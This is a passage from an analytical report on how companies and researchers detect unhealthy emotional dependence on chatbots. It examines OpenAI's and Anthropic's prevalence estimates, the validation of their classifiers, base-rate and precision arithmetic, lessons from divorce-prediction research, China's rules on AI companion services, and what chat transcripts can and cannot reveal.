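OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also produce false positives. But it does not report the precision or recall of the system behind the 0.15% estimate.

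OpenAI's later measurements describe its models more than its users. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model's emotional reliance score, measured on deliberately difficult conversations, rose from .507 to .976 after an update. A system card is a safety report that a company publishes with a model. *GPT-5.5 Instant*, a system card from May 2026, describes a harder test that uses simulated conversations with many turns. In *GPT-5.6*, from July 2026, the main measure on the difficult conversations is whether the model's output breaks policy.

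These tests are useful because a company can change its chatbot's replies more easily than its users' lives. But a model could get a perfect score while the number of dependent users doubled, so the scores can't be used to update the 0.15% figure.

Automated scoring of replies also needs human checks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, from April 2026, explains an unexpected score in the "hate" category. The company investigated and found that the cause was requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation.

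OpenAI also said in October 2026 that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This measure could help identify extreme use, but not dependence.

### Anthropic's four-level scale

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of its coding. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether conversations with its chatbot, Claude, could lead people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values or take actions they would regret. They call this disempowerment. They count reliance and dependency among the factors that may make it more likely, along with attachment, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority.

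The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations on each scale from "none" to "severe".

| Level | Reliance and dependency | Example of what a user might say |
|---|---|---|
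| None | The AI is one resource among many | The AI is helpful for preparing for a pay review |
| Mild | Habitual checking or unease without it, but the user copes | It feels strange to study alone now |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without it, and distress when it is unavailable | Nothing else calms me down |
| Severe | Unable to function without it | I can't even choose lunch without asking |

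The instructions include the rule "Extensive use does not equal dependency" and tell the model to focus on what happens when the AI is unavailable. Long conversations, personal disclosures and frequent questions don't count as evidence of dependence by themselves. The nurse who vents after night shifts would be rated "none" if she copes well without the chatbot, but would receive two overreliance codes under Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy. Of the schemes here that cover dependence, both the three companies' and the academic ones, this one comes closest to measuring unhealthy dependence.

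The boundaries between levels are less clear than the rule. One example of "moderate" is a person with chronic anxiety who uses the AI three or four times a week but also has a therapist and a supportive partner. When the AI is unavailable, this person finds it harder to calm down but manages, which sounds like the definition of "mild". An example of "severe" is a person whose basic functioning is intact, although the definition says the user cannot function. Two careful coders could easily disagree about either case.

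### What one conversation can support

Opus 4.5 rated 3,850 conversations, about 0.26% of the sample, as moderate or severe for reliance and dependency. The screening model probably removed some others. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it excluded 9% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one of the four risk factors. If it excluded the same share of the reliance and dependency cases, the figure would be about 0.28%. But the test compared the screening model with Opus, so it can't reveal cases that both would miss.

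Anthropic's figures are shares of conversations, not people. If 1,000 people have ten conversations each and 26 of the 10,000 conversations are flagged, the flags could come from as many as 26 people or as few as three. Anthropic's 0.26% therefore couldn't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users even if both companies had measured the same thing.

Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. This is a serious problem because the scale's examples include 15 to 20 conversations over three months and daily use for four months, which the model can detect only if the user mentions them. If the student who cannot put his chatbot down at night opened four new conversations in one evening and never said that he was struggling to stop, each conversation could be rated "none".

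The study also found that conversations rated higher for reliance were more likely to be rated as potentially disempowering. Some of this link may come from overlap in the definitions. A user who asks the AI to make every decision meets part of both the description of severe reliance and the scale for handing over one's actions. The same model also rated both from the same text, so a misreading of the user could affect both ratings.

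User approval would be a poor way to check the ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. As with the survey of Replika users mentioned earlier, people may like conversations that are not good for them.

### What "within one level" hides

The study's main evidence for its ratings is that over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test. The table shows how well two useless classifiers would do on two invented sets of 100 conversations.

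| Classifier | Mostly "none" (80 none, 15 mild, 4 moderate, 1 severe) | Evenly mixed (25 of each) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "none" | 80% exact, 95% within one level | 25% exact, 50% within one level |
| Always answers "mild" | 15% exact, 99% within one level | 25% exact, 75% within one level |

A classifier that ignores the conversation can score 99% on the first set, but a score above 95% on the second would be hard to get without some skill.

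The actual test had 50 English conversations, each rated on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated as severe, so the test was probably harder than the first invented set. However, a conversation that is severe on one scale may be "none" on the others. If all 50 had been severe on exactly one scale and "none" on the other six, a classifier that always answered "none" would have scored 86%. The appendix does not give the number of human ratings at each level, so readers can't work out how much better Opus did than such a classifier.

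The appendix reports exact agreement of 74.29%. Of the 350 ratings, 260 matched the human rating, 77 were one level off and 13 were further off. The reliance scale was among the scales with the highest exact agreement, but its figure is uncertain because it is based on only 50 ratings.

An error of one level can greatly change the prevalence estimate, because the estimate counts every conversation rated moderate or above. Suppose a classifier rated every mild conversation as moderate and got the rest right. All its ratings would be within one level, but the estimate for the first invented set would be 20% instead of 5%. To support their estimate, Sharma and colleagues should have reported how often Opus placed conversations on the correct side of the line between mild and moderate.

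Only one person provided the human ratings, so nobody can tell whether the 90 mismatches were mistakes by Opus, mistakes by that person or cases on which reasonable people would disagree. The test conversations also came from users who had rated Claude's replies, and the researchers acknowledge that such conversations may include more problems than usual. Accuracy on them may not carry over to the random sample.

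Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as precise estimates, and they published their full instructions so that others can test those instructions. A team with its own conversations and several trained coders could measure agreement on the scale without Anthropic's help.

### The three efforts against the standards of human coding

| Standard | Phang and colleagues | OpenAI, October 2025 | Sharma and colleagues |
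|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Emotional cues, including possible dependence | Heightened emotional attachment | Difficulty functioning without the AI |
| Unit of analysis | Message or conversation, then totals for each user | Message, and user in a given week | Single conversation |
| Written codes | Short prompts, published | Brief description | Long instructions with examples, published |
| Human labels | Small internal set, size not given | Clinicians rated replies; no labels of users reported | 50 conversations |
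| Agreement between people | Not reported | 71–77%, for replies only | Not measurable with one person |
| Agreement between people and model | Not reported | Not reported | 74% exact, 96% within one level |
| Correction for chance | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Evidence from outside the transcript | Surveys and trial questionnaires | None reported for the estimate | None |

None of the three would meet the standard that Ha and colleagues set for their coders, either before or during the real coding. Anthropic's coding comes closest, while OpenAI and MIT's study has much better evidence about the users. Applying Anthropic's scale to the conversations of participants who also filled in questionnaires would combine the two strengths.

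Both companies give privacy as a reason for analysing conversations automatically. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on ordinary conversations without anyone reading them and kept only the labels. Sharma and colleagues had Claude summarise groups of similar conversations to study patterns without reading individual chats. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations, even for research on their wellbeing.

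The other reason to automate coding is that human reading does not scale well. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with disturbing content among millions of messages. Phang and colleagues made about 36 million classifications. Even with automated coding, Sharma and colleagues used a cheaper model first to reduce the cost.

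These are good reasons not to have people code every conversation, but a validation set needs only a small sample. The trial's participants had consented to analysis of their individual data, and Phang and colleagues list the chance to examine conversations closely as an advantage of a trial. Two people coding 1% of the trial's 31,857 conversations would each have read about 320. For rarer behaviour, a company could pay users to donate their chat histories, as Hwang and colleagues did. OpenAI could also publish the size of its existing validation sets and the agreement for each classifier without revealing users' messages.

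## Is a detector accurate enough to flag an individual user?

The estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic describe groups, such as a share of weekly users or of conversations. A company might also want to act on one person, for example by offering help to the student who can't put his chatbot down at night. That takes a much more accurate detector, because a group estimate can be right even when many individual labels are wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 100 users and misses 100 who are unhealthily dependent, its total is correct, but it has mislabeled 200 people.

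Researchers who know a detector's error rates can also correct a biased count with the formula given earlier, but the corrected count doesn't show which flags are wrong.

### Predicting which couples will divorce

Relationship scientists ran into this problem when they tried to predict divorce. Several teams coded how couples talked and reported about 90% accuracy in predicting who would divorce. The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* cites 93.6% from a 1992 study.

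Accuracy here means the share of all couples whose outcome matched the prediction, and it can easily be high when most marriages last. In 2000, the University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce, marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* reported a study in which 16 of 95 couples divorced. Predicting that every couple would stay together would have been correct for the other 79, or 83%.

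The Gottman Institute defends the divorce predictions by comparing one group of newlyweds to an urn with 130 white balls for lasting marriages and 17 red balls for divorces. It calculates that the odds of sorting the balls blindly with 90% accuracy are vanishingly small. This is good evidence against random guessing. But predicting that every marriage would last would have been 88% accurate, so the comparison does little to show that the method can identify the couples who will divorce.

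Heyman and his colleague Amy Slep ran a better test. They used a large, nationally representative survey to build an equation that classified 90% of couples correctly, about as well as the well-known studies of coded conversations. Then they cross-validated the equation by applying it to couples whose data they had not used to build it. Accuracy fell by a third, and when the equation predicted a divorce, it was right only 29% of the time. They got similar results when they built equations to predict physical and emotional abuse from data on more than 30,000 people.

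### Why the predictions looked so good

Part of the explanation is overfitting, which happens when an equation matches accidents of the data used to build it. Suppose a researcher has recordings of ten couples, five of whom later divorced, and looks for a pair of codes that separates the two groups. A scheme with 40 codes has 780 possible pairs. If every pair were unrelated to divorce and had a 50% chance of being right about any couple, each pair would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten. If the pairs were also independent of each other, the researcher would have a roughly even chance of finding at least one that was right about all ten. That pair would be right about half of the next ten couples, on average.

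Heyman says that when statistical software chooses how much weight to give each behaviour, it reconstructs outcomes that the researchers already know. He adds that overfitting is worst in samples of under 100, which are typical of couples research, and that many studies made it worse by recruiting unusually happy and unusually unhappy couples.

The Gottman Institute replies that six of Gottman's seven studies made true predictions, because each started from a hypothesis about what leads to divorce. But the hypothesis that contempt matters does not set how much contempt should count as a prediction of divorce, and researchers who choose that cut-off after they know who divorced can still overfit. *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002), from the same research programme, calls its own model post hoc. The model is based on the 21 of 79 couples who divorced over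 14 years. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce*, which is generally sympathetic to this research, accepts that no study of this kind predicted outcomes before they were known.

Low prevalence also makes predictions less useful, even without overfitting. Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions, part 2* quotes a calculation for 1,000 couples, of whom 160 divorce. An equation that misclassifies 20% of each group would correctly flag 128 divorces and wrongly flag 168 lasting marriages, so only 43% of its divorce predictions would be right.

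The defenders have a stronger argument about the behaviours themselves. The Gottman Institute says other teams have replicated some of the divorce findings, and Heyman agrees that contempt, belligerence and defensiveness appear to be risk factors for divorce. But he objects to using them to predict whether a particular couple will divorce. The invented figures below show how both sides can be right.

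| | Divorced | Stayed together | Share divorced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent contempt | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| Little contempt | 70 | 630 | 10% |

Contempt triples the risk of divorce in this example. That would be an important finding, and it would give a therapist a reason to ask a contemptuous couple how things are going. But a therapist who told all 300 contemptuous couples that they would divorce would be wrong about 210 of them, and would fail to warn 70 other couples who did divorce.

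Heyman recommends ignoring claims that a model can predict individual outcomes unless the exact equation and cut-off also work on an independent sample. The same rule makes sense for chatbot classifiers, so Nguyen and colleagues' detectors would need testing on new conversations before anyone used them to judge a user.

### The arithmetic for chatbot users

Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot is probably much rarer than divorce. Suppose it affects 0.15% of a million users, which is OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

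There are 1,500 dependent users, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500. Its precision is 1,350 ÷ 11,335, or about 12%. In general:

Precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

This detector is right about 99% of users, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85%. Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving recall. Even if the detector caught every dependent user, its precision, the share of flagged users who are actually dependent, would rise only to 13%.

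| False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

Prevalence matters just as much. If 5% of a companion app's users were unhealthily dependent, the detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 83%. A company that tested a detector on its companion app and then used it on a general assistant could therefore greatly overestimate its precision if dependence is rarer among the assistant's users.

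Low prevalence also makes a corrected count more sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. The detector here flags 1.13% of users. Researchers who assumed a false alarm rate of 0.9% when it was actually 1% would estimate a prevalence of 0.26% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI's own figure of 0.15% is similarly sensitive. If it is the uncorrected share of users flagged, a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would mean that about two-thirds of the flags were wrong.

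### Rare messages

True cases are even rarer for a detector that checks single messages. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues coded, about one user turn in 800 contained an exclusivity claim, but their detector tests had one true case for every four negative examples. The best detector for exclusivity claims raised no false alarms in these tests.

A test with no false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a detector makes no false alarms on 320 negative examples. With an actual false alarm rate of 0.93%, it would have a 5% chance of that result, so the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%.

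If 100 of every 80,000 ordinary turns were exclusivity claims, a detector with 92% recall would find 92 of them but wrongly flag about 743 other turns, for a precision of 11%. Precision could be much higher in practice, because half the negative examples in Nguyen and colleagues' tests contained another overreliance code and were probably harder to classify than ordinary turns. We can't tell from the tests whether it would be.

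To show that at least half of the detector's flags would be right, the team would need to test it on about 2,600 negative examples and get no false alarms. These examples are easy to collect because nearly all randomly chosen turns are negative, but two people would have to read them.

Long transcripts and long message histories both make false flags more likely. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 1,000 at random, someone who sends 1,000 messages a month has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that month. A company therefore shouldn't label someone as dependent based on one flagged message.

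### A mental-health classifier tested on public chats

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an LLM classifier's accuracy and its results on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. The classifier looked for mental health content, which is much broader than dependence. It scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how clinical the language was and how severe the distress was.

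Two people separately coded 370 conversations as related to mental health or not. They agreed on 94% (kappa = .65), and a third person settled the 22 disagreements. Judged against these labels, the classifier flagged 87% of the conversations related to mental health (its recall, or sensitivity) and 5% of the others (a specificity of 95%). Of the conversations it flagged, 67% were related to mental health (its precision).

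That precision applies only where mental health conversations are about as common as they were in the test. The published figures imply that roughly 10% of the 370 test conversations were about mental health. If a detector with the same error rates looked for something found in 0.21% of conversations, its precision would be under 4%.

The 0.21% figure is McBain and colleagues' own estimate under a narrow definition that requires an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. Under a broad definition that includes any conversation touching on mental health, their estimate is 4.90%, or 23 times as high. The study's main point is that companies and journalists can publish very different figures because they define the problem differently.

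False alarms could also inflate the broad estimate. The classifier flagged 4.90% of conversations, and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag about that many even if none of them concerned mental health. Some of the flags must be right, so the false alarm rate on the full dataset was probably lower than in the test. If it was 3%, the correction formula gives a true prevalence of about 2.3%, and about 40% of the flags were right. The published 95% confidence interval is narrow (4.84% to 4.95%) because it includes sampling error but not the classifier's mistakes.

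The 0.21% estimate doesn't have this problem, because a rule that flags so few conversations can't have a 5% false alarm rate. But the human coders judged only whether a conversation was related to mental health, so their labels don't show how many of the 1,317 conversations flagged under the narrow definition actually met it.

### Making a flag more reliable

The simplest remedy is to act only on people the detector flags more than once. Suppose a company runs the detector from the million-user example in two separate weeks. If its errors are independent from week to week, the detector will flag 1,215 people correctly and about 100 wrongly in both weeks, raising precision from 12% to 92%.

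The errors won't be independent, though. A novelist who drafts love letters in the first person will probably do it again next week, and so will someone who calls every piece of software "my best friend". If a fifth of the people wrongly flagged in the first week are wrongly flagged again, precision will be only 38%. Waiting for a second flag also delays help, misses people who go through one very bad week, and requires the company to keep a record of who looked dependent.

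Another option is to send the flagged users' conversations to a slower, more thorough classifier. Its task is easier than the first classifier's because a larger share of these users, 12%, are dependent. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly keeps 5% of the others, 1,215 correct flags and 499 wrong ones will remain, for a precision of 71%. The team has to measure that 5% false-positive rate on conversations that the first classifier flagged, because these are the confusing cases and two LLMs may well misclassify the same ones.

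Having people review the flags instead would take a large staff. At a service with 100 million users, the original detector would produce about 1.1 million flags each time it ran. If it ran weekly and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 4,700 full-time reviewers. If the second classifier screened the flags first, it would need about 700.

Human review also reduces users' privacy, because without that second classifier strangers would read the conversations of seven people who are fine for every one who is dependent. The reviewers would also make mistakes. McBain and colleagues' coders reached a kappa of only .65 on whether a conversation concerned mental health, which seems easier to judge than whether someone's reliance has become unhealthy.

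### Choosing a response that can be wrong

A company can accept more false alarms if its response does little harm to people it flags by mistake. At 12% precision, about seven flags are wrong for every correct one, so acting on a flag is worthwhile only if it helps a dependent user more than seven times as much as it harms someone who isn't dependent.

| Response to a flag | What happens if the company wrongly flags the nurse |
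|---|---|
| The chatbot asks whether a colleague would understand what the shift was like | She answers or ignores it |
| A pop-up suggests taking a break | She is mildly annoyed |
| The company limits her to 30 minutes a day | She loses support when her friends are asleep |
| The company contacts her mother | Her mother learns that she confides in a chatbot, and she may stop confiding in anyone |

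The first response would be reasonable even with a poor detector. The last would be hard to justify for suspected dependence at any precision a company could realistically achieve. A time limit could also hurt someone the detector flagged correctly, since a person who can't cope without a chatbot may be distressed to lose it suddenly.

Some responses are so mild that a chatbot can use them without a detector. If asking about friends doesn't harm the 9,985 people flagged by mistake, the chatbot could do it whenever any user seems upset. That would reach the 150 dependent users whom the detector misses, and the company wouldn't have to keep a list of flagged users. But people may learn to ignore advice that everyone gets.

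McBain and colleagues suggest matching the response to the type of conversation. Crises need reliable detection and a way to escalate them, while broader emotional conversations may need attention to dependence. This seems right because a user who describes a suicide plan may be in danger that night, whereas a company that suspects dependence usually has time to gather more evidence.

McBain and colleagues did not test whether this kind of monitoring improves anyone's health. A company could test whether a gentle response helps by giving it to a random half of flagged users and following up with both halves. But if only the 12% of flagged users who are dependent can benefit, the average effect will be about an eighth as large as in a trial of dependent users alone. The company would then need roughly 70 times as many participants as in that trial, which only a large company could manage.

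### What China's rules require

China has gone further than most countries in making companies responsible for users' dependence. The draft rules on human-like AI services, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide or harm themselves, a human would have had to take over the conversation.

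The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, omit both the human takeover and the duty to assess each user's degree of dependence (full text translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Providers must still be able to warn of the risk of excessive dependence. When they find that a user shows signs of it, they must remind the user that the content comes from an AI, using a pop-up or something equally noticeable.

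The rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so customer service bots and work assistants that don't offer it are exempt. They also ban providers from flattering users so much that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. Providers can comply with that ban by changing how the chatbot behaves, without deciding which users are dependent.

The rules don't define excessive dependence or specify how accurate a detector must be. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a safety assessment that covers how they identify users in extreme situations, but dependence isn't listed as a required topic. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for loose definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who counts as vulnerable. They want providers to consider users' mental state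 as well, which would require more inferences about individuals.

A pop-up reminding users that the chatbot is software is a sensible response to an unreliable flag, since a user who gets one by mistake can close it. It may not help correctly flagged users much, because many of the early Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting their chatbot already knew it was software.

Providers must also remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, which requires no classifier. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. Under the draft rules, providers would have had to tell users to take a break, whereas the final version only requires them to remind users how long they have been talking.

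The rules reserve the most intrusive response for emergencies. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws intervene only in extreme cases like these.

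Chinese providers must give users they identify as minors a specific way to complain, but an adult they wrongly identify as dependent has only the general complaints process.

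## How much of a relationship can a transcript show?

Even a detector that classified every message correctly would analyze only what people type to a chatbot. Couples researchers have a similar problem because they film only ten or fifteen minutes of a relationship, and some of their evidence shows how much an observer misses.

### Insiders and outsiders

In *Representativeness of Observed Couple Interaction*, Foster, Caplan and Howe (1997) studied 239 couples in which one partner had recently lost a job. Each couple spent 15 minutes at home discussing on camera how they were coping. The partners then went to separate rooms, and each rated how supportive or undermining the other had been. Trained coders later labelled the recordings.

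The share of a person's remarks that coders marked as emotionally validating correlated at only about .3 with how much support the partner reported. Remarks they marked as invalidating, such as personal criticism, correlated more strongly with reports of undermining, at .45 for men and .49 for women.

Unreliable coding probably explains only part of the gap. If the coders' totals had a reliability of .70 and the partners' ratings .90, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation for support from .30 to .38 and the average for undermining from .47 to .59. The rest of the gap suggests that partners and coders were judging different things. *Spouse observation methodology*, a study of people who recorded their partners' behaviour, concludes that such records are best understood as reports of how the behaviour affected the person recording it. If Ruth reports that Colin was cold to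 her and a coder marks him as dejected, both may be right, because Ruth is reporting how his silence felt and the coder is judging its cause.

In Foster and colleagues' data, partners' ratings of support in the discussion correlated with their satisfaction at about .5, while coders' ratings of validation correlated with it at only .25 to .33. The gap may not mean that partners judge support better than coders do, because the same person supplied both the support rating and the satisfaction score, and a grudge would lower both.

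The people in a conversation may also disagree with each other about it. In *Reading the Social Clock*, a study of pairs in casual and conflict conversations, neither person's ratings correlated significantly with the other's or with observers' impressions of rapport. A chatbot user is the only person in the conversation, so no partner can dispute the user's account.

Asking users about their own transcripts would still help. Foster and colleagues asked each partner whether the other had shown more or less sympathy than in their usual difficult conversations. These ratings, unlike similar ratings of undermining, identified groups of couples for whom the coders' data were a noticeably better or worse guide to the relationship.

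A research team could show volunteers ten of their own chatbot conversations and ask whether each was typical, whether they meant what they wrote and what they did afterwards. A nurse might explain that she sent forty messages one night because a patient had died. A student might insist that he could stop whenever he liked. That would not prove he could, but if two coders had judged him dependent, the researchers would know they needed other evidence about him.

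### Life outside the chat

A transcript shows a user's friendships, sleep and use of other apps only if the user writes about them. A student who has stopped calling his sister may never mention her to the chatbot. If he talks to Replika at night and ChatGPT during the day, each company's transcripts show only part of his reliance on chatbots.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how chats relate to well-being. It is the final version of the Character.AI survey described earlier. Of the 1,131 participants, 237 also donated chats, totaling 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. The researchers identified companionship use in three ways and compared each with a well-being score covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging.

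| Measure of companionship use | People who met it | Association with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% | −.48 |
| Described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% | −.32 |
| Had at least one donated session that an LLM classified as companionship | 92.9% of donors | −.27, using the share of sessions |

Companionship use was linked to lower well-being on all three measures. The sizes of these links aren't directly comparable, because the first two measures compare groups of people and the third uses the proportion of each person's sessions that involved companionship.

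The measures agreed much less about who was using a chatbot for companionship. Nearly half of the people who gave another main reason still described a companion. The finding that 92.9% of donors had a companion-like conversation is hard to reconcile with another published result, that 47.8% of people who gave another main reason had one. Only about 133 people in the whole survey chose companionship as their main reason, so at least 104 of the donors did not. If 47.8% of those 104 had such a conversation, the figure for all donors could not exceed 77%.

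The survey and chat data also gave different results on heavy use. In the full survey, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being after researchers accounted for companionship, but there was no such link among the people who donated their chats. Companionship appeared worse for intensive users only when people chose their main reason for using chatbots from a list, not when researchers used their descriptions or their chats.

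The donors may simply have differed from the other participants. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, donors had lower well-being and disclosed more to chatbots. The supplement's text and table contradict each other on whether donors used chatbots more or less intensively.

The number of close friends and relatives a person had was one of the strongest predictors of well-being, but it may never come up in the chats. A statistical model that included intensity and companionship explained about 14% of the variance in well-being, while one that included intensity and the number of close friends and relatives explained 27%. Some of that improvement reflects overlap between the measures, because a person with many close friends will naturally score higher on well-being items about loneliness and support.

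In their one-year follow-up, Zhang and colleagues looked for displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Participants who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about .14). Multiplying these gives a tiny indirect effect of about −.02. Once the model included in-person time, the remaining link between intensity of chatbot use and well-being was no longer statistically significant.

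This fits the idea that chatbots displace time with people, but the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's social life shrank. Loneliness may also come before chatbot use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries that suggests a loop in which lonely people seek out chatbots and may become lonelier as a result. Stanford HAI announced the Character.AI survey under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), but a survey taken only once can't establish that loneliness worsened.

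Chat logs contain some indirect evidence about the rest of a person's life. If the student's messages continue until 4 a.m. and start again at 7, he is probably not sleeping enough. The nurse's log might look similar because she works nights. A short monthly questionnaire about sleep, time with friends and use of other chatbots would distinguish the two cases. A company would need answers from only a sample of its users to learn how well its codes track these parts of their lives.

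### Dependence that develops over weeks

People often start relying on a chatbot without deciding to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 US adults who used general-purpose LLMs at least weekly for emotional support. Eight also kept a diary for four weeks, and eight gave a final interview. Most had begun with practical tasks, such as coursework or planning, and gradually moved on to personal matters, a change the researchers call relational drift. One participant could not remember how the change started and noticed it only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting.

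A coder who read only one of this person's conversations would have missed the change, because the early ones contained nothing unusual and the late ones did not show what had come before. Some signs of dependence appear when people use the chatbot less. One man who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT felt something like withdrawal after he cut back. His distress came from having fewer conversations, so a coder who read the log for those weeks might have thought he was doing better.

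The interviews also show why the same transcript can have different explanations. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate. Another wanted a person to talk to but had nobody. Vecchione and colleagues argue that apparent overreliance may reflect other kinds of support that failed or were never available. The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only 18 participants, all of whom already used LLMs for support.

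Comparing people with their own past can reveal changes that a single week's messages would miss. Suppose two users each ask a chatbot to make a personal decision in 20% of this week's messages. Two months ago, the first did so in 2% of messages and the second in 20%. A detector that looked only at this week would treat them the same, though only the first has changed. Normal variation complicates the comparison, since couples' behaviour changed a good deal in a single week.

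It is less clear that a change in coded behaviour means a change in how someone is doing. Johnson, Lavner and colleagues (2021) tested this with couples in *Within-Couple Associations Between Communication and Relationship Satisfaction Over Time*. In one of their three studies, 365 Swiss couples visited a laboratory once a year for five years and discussed a disagreement for eight minutes. Coders used a version of SPAFF to mark positive and negative behaviour in each ten-second interval.

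The researchers found that couples were less satisfied in years when they were more negative than their own usual trend, but the link was weak. Changes in the woman's observed negativity correlated with both partners' satisfaction at −.11 to −.30, while changes in the man's had no reliable link with either partner's. A rise in observed negativity did not predict lower satisfaction a year later. If the same is true of chatbot users, a rising count of dependent-sounding messages may accompany trouble but be of little use in predicting it.

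A year may be too long a gap between measurements. In another of the studies, couples filled in questionnaires every four months, and when women reported a rise in negative communication, their satisfaction later fell modestly. Chat logs would let researchers test much shorter gaps if users also regularly answered questions about their well-being.

Johnson and colleagues' study of Swiss couples gives another reason to be careful about trends. Over five years, coders recorded more and more negative behaviour, while the couples reported less and less. Satisfaction fell slightly, which seems to support the coders' ratings, but the couples may also have stopped being polite for the camera after a few visits. The coders had practised for at least 60 hours and reached a kappa of .90, but agreement between coders can't show whether the couples were getting worse or just getting used to the laboratory.

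### Role-play, jokes and fiction

An LLM classified 68% of the donated Character.AI sessions as containing romantic role-play and 80% as containing emotional support, so many sessions had both. Examples in the supplement suggest that the support category mixed fact with fiction. One user discussed depression with a chatbot that played a therapist. Another asked a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like a fantasy story. In an example from the dark role-play category, a user described making and selling methamphetamine as personal experience, but the summary doesn't show whether the user was confessing or playing a character.

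Even one short message can be hard to classify. Suppose a user writes, "Please don't go. I can't get through tonight without you."

| What the earlier messages contain | Most likely meaning | What a coder should record |
|---|---|---|
| The user has set a story in wartime and is playing a soldier's wife | A line of dialogue | Fiction, with distress that belongs to the character |
| The user has spent three hours on a spreadsheet, and the chatbot has warned that the daily message limit is near | A joke, with some real frustration | Irony, with reliance on the chatbot for a task |
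| The user has cancelled dinner with his sister and described panicking during last night's outage | A sincere plea | Emotional reliance and distress at separation |

The third user has the strongest signs of unhealthy dependence, but the coder would still want to know whether the transcript shows only one terrible week. The first user may not be fine either. If she plays the same wife for three hours every night and cries when the soldier leaves, she may be using the story to express her own loneliness.

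Nguyen and colleagues removed role-play transcripts from their study, and OpenAI instructed its classifiers to ignore fiction that users wanted help writing. Both choices reduce false alarms, but they could also cause researchers to miss a person whose whole attachment takes place inside a story. A better approach is to give each message two codes, one for the behaviour and one for whether it seems sincere, ironic, fictional or unclear. Researchers can then see how much their results change when they leave out the fiction. Without the "unclear" option, coders would sometimes guess, and a team can learn to guess the same way.

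A coder should not remove a code for attachment just because the user adds, "I know you're only a program." For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 frequent users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. People formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. The man with the romantic companion in Vecchione and colleagues' study knew that she was software, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to her.

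### Whose idea of a healthy conversation?

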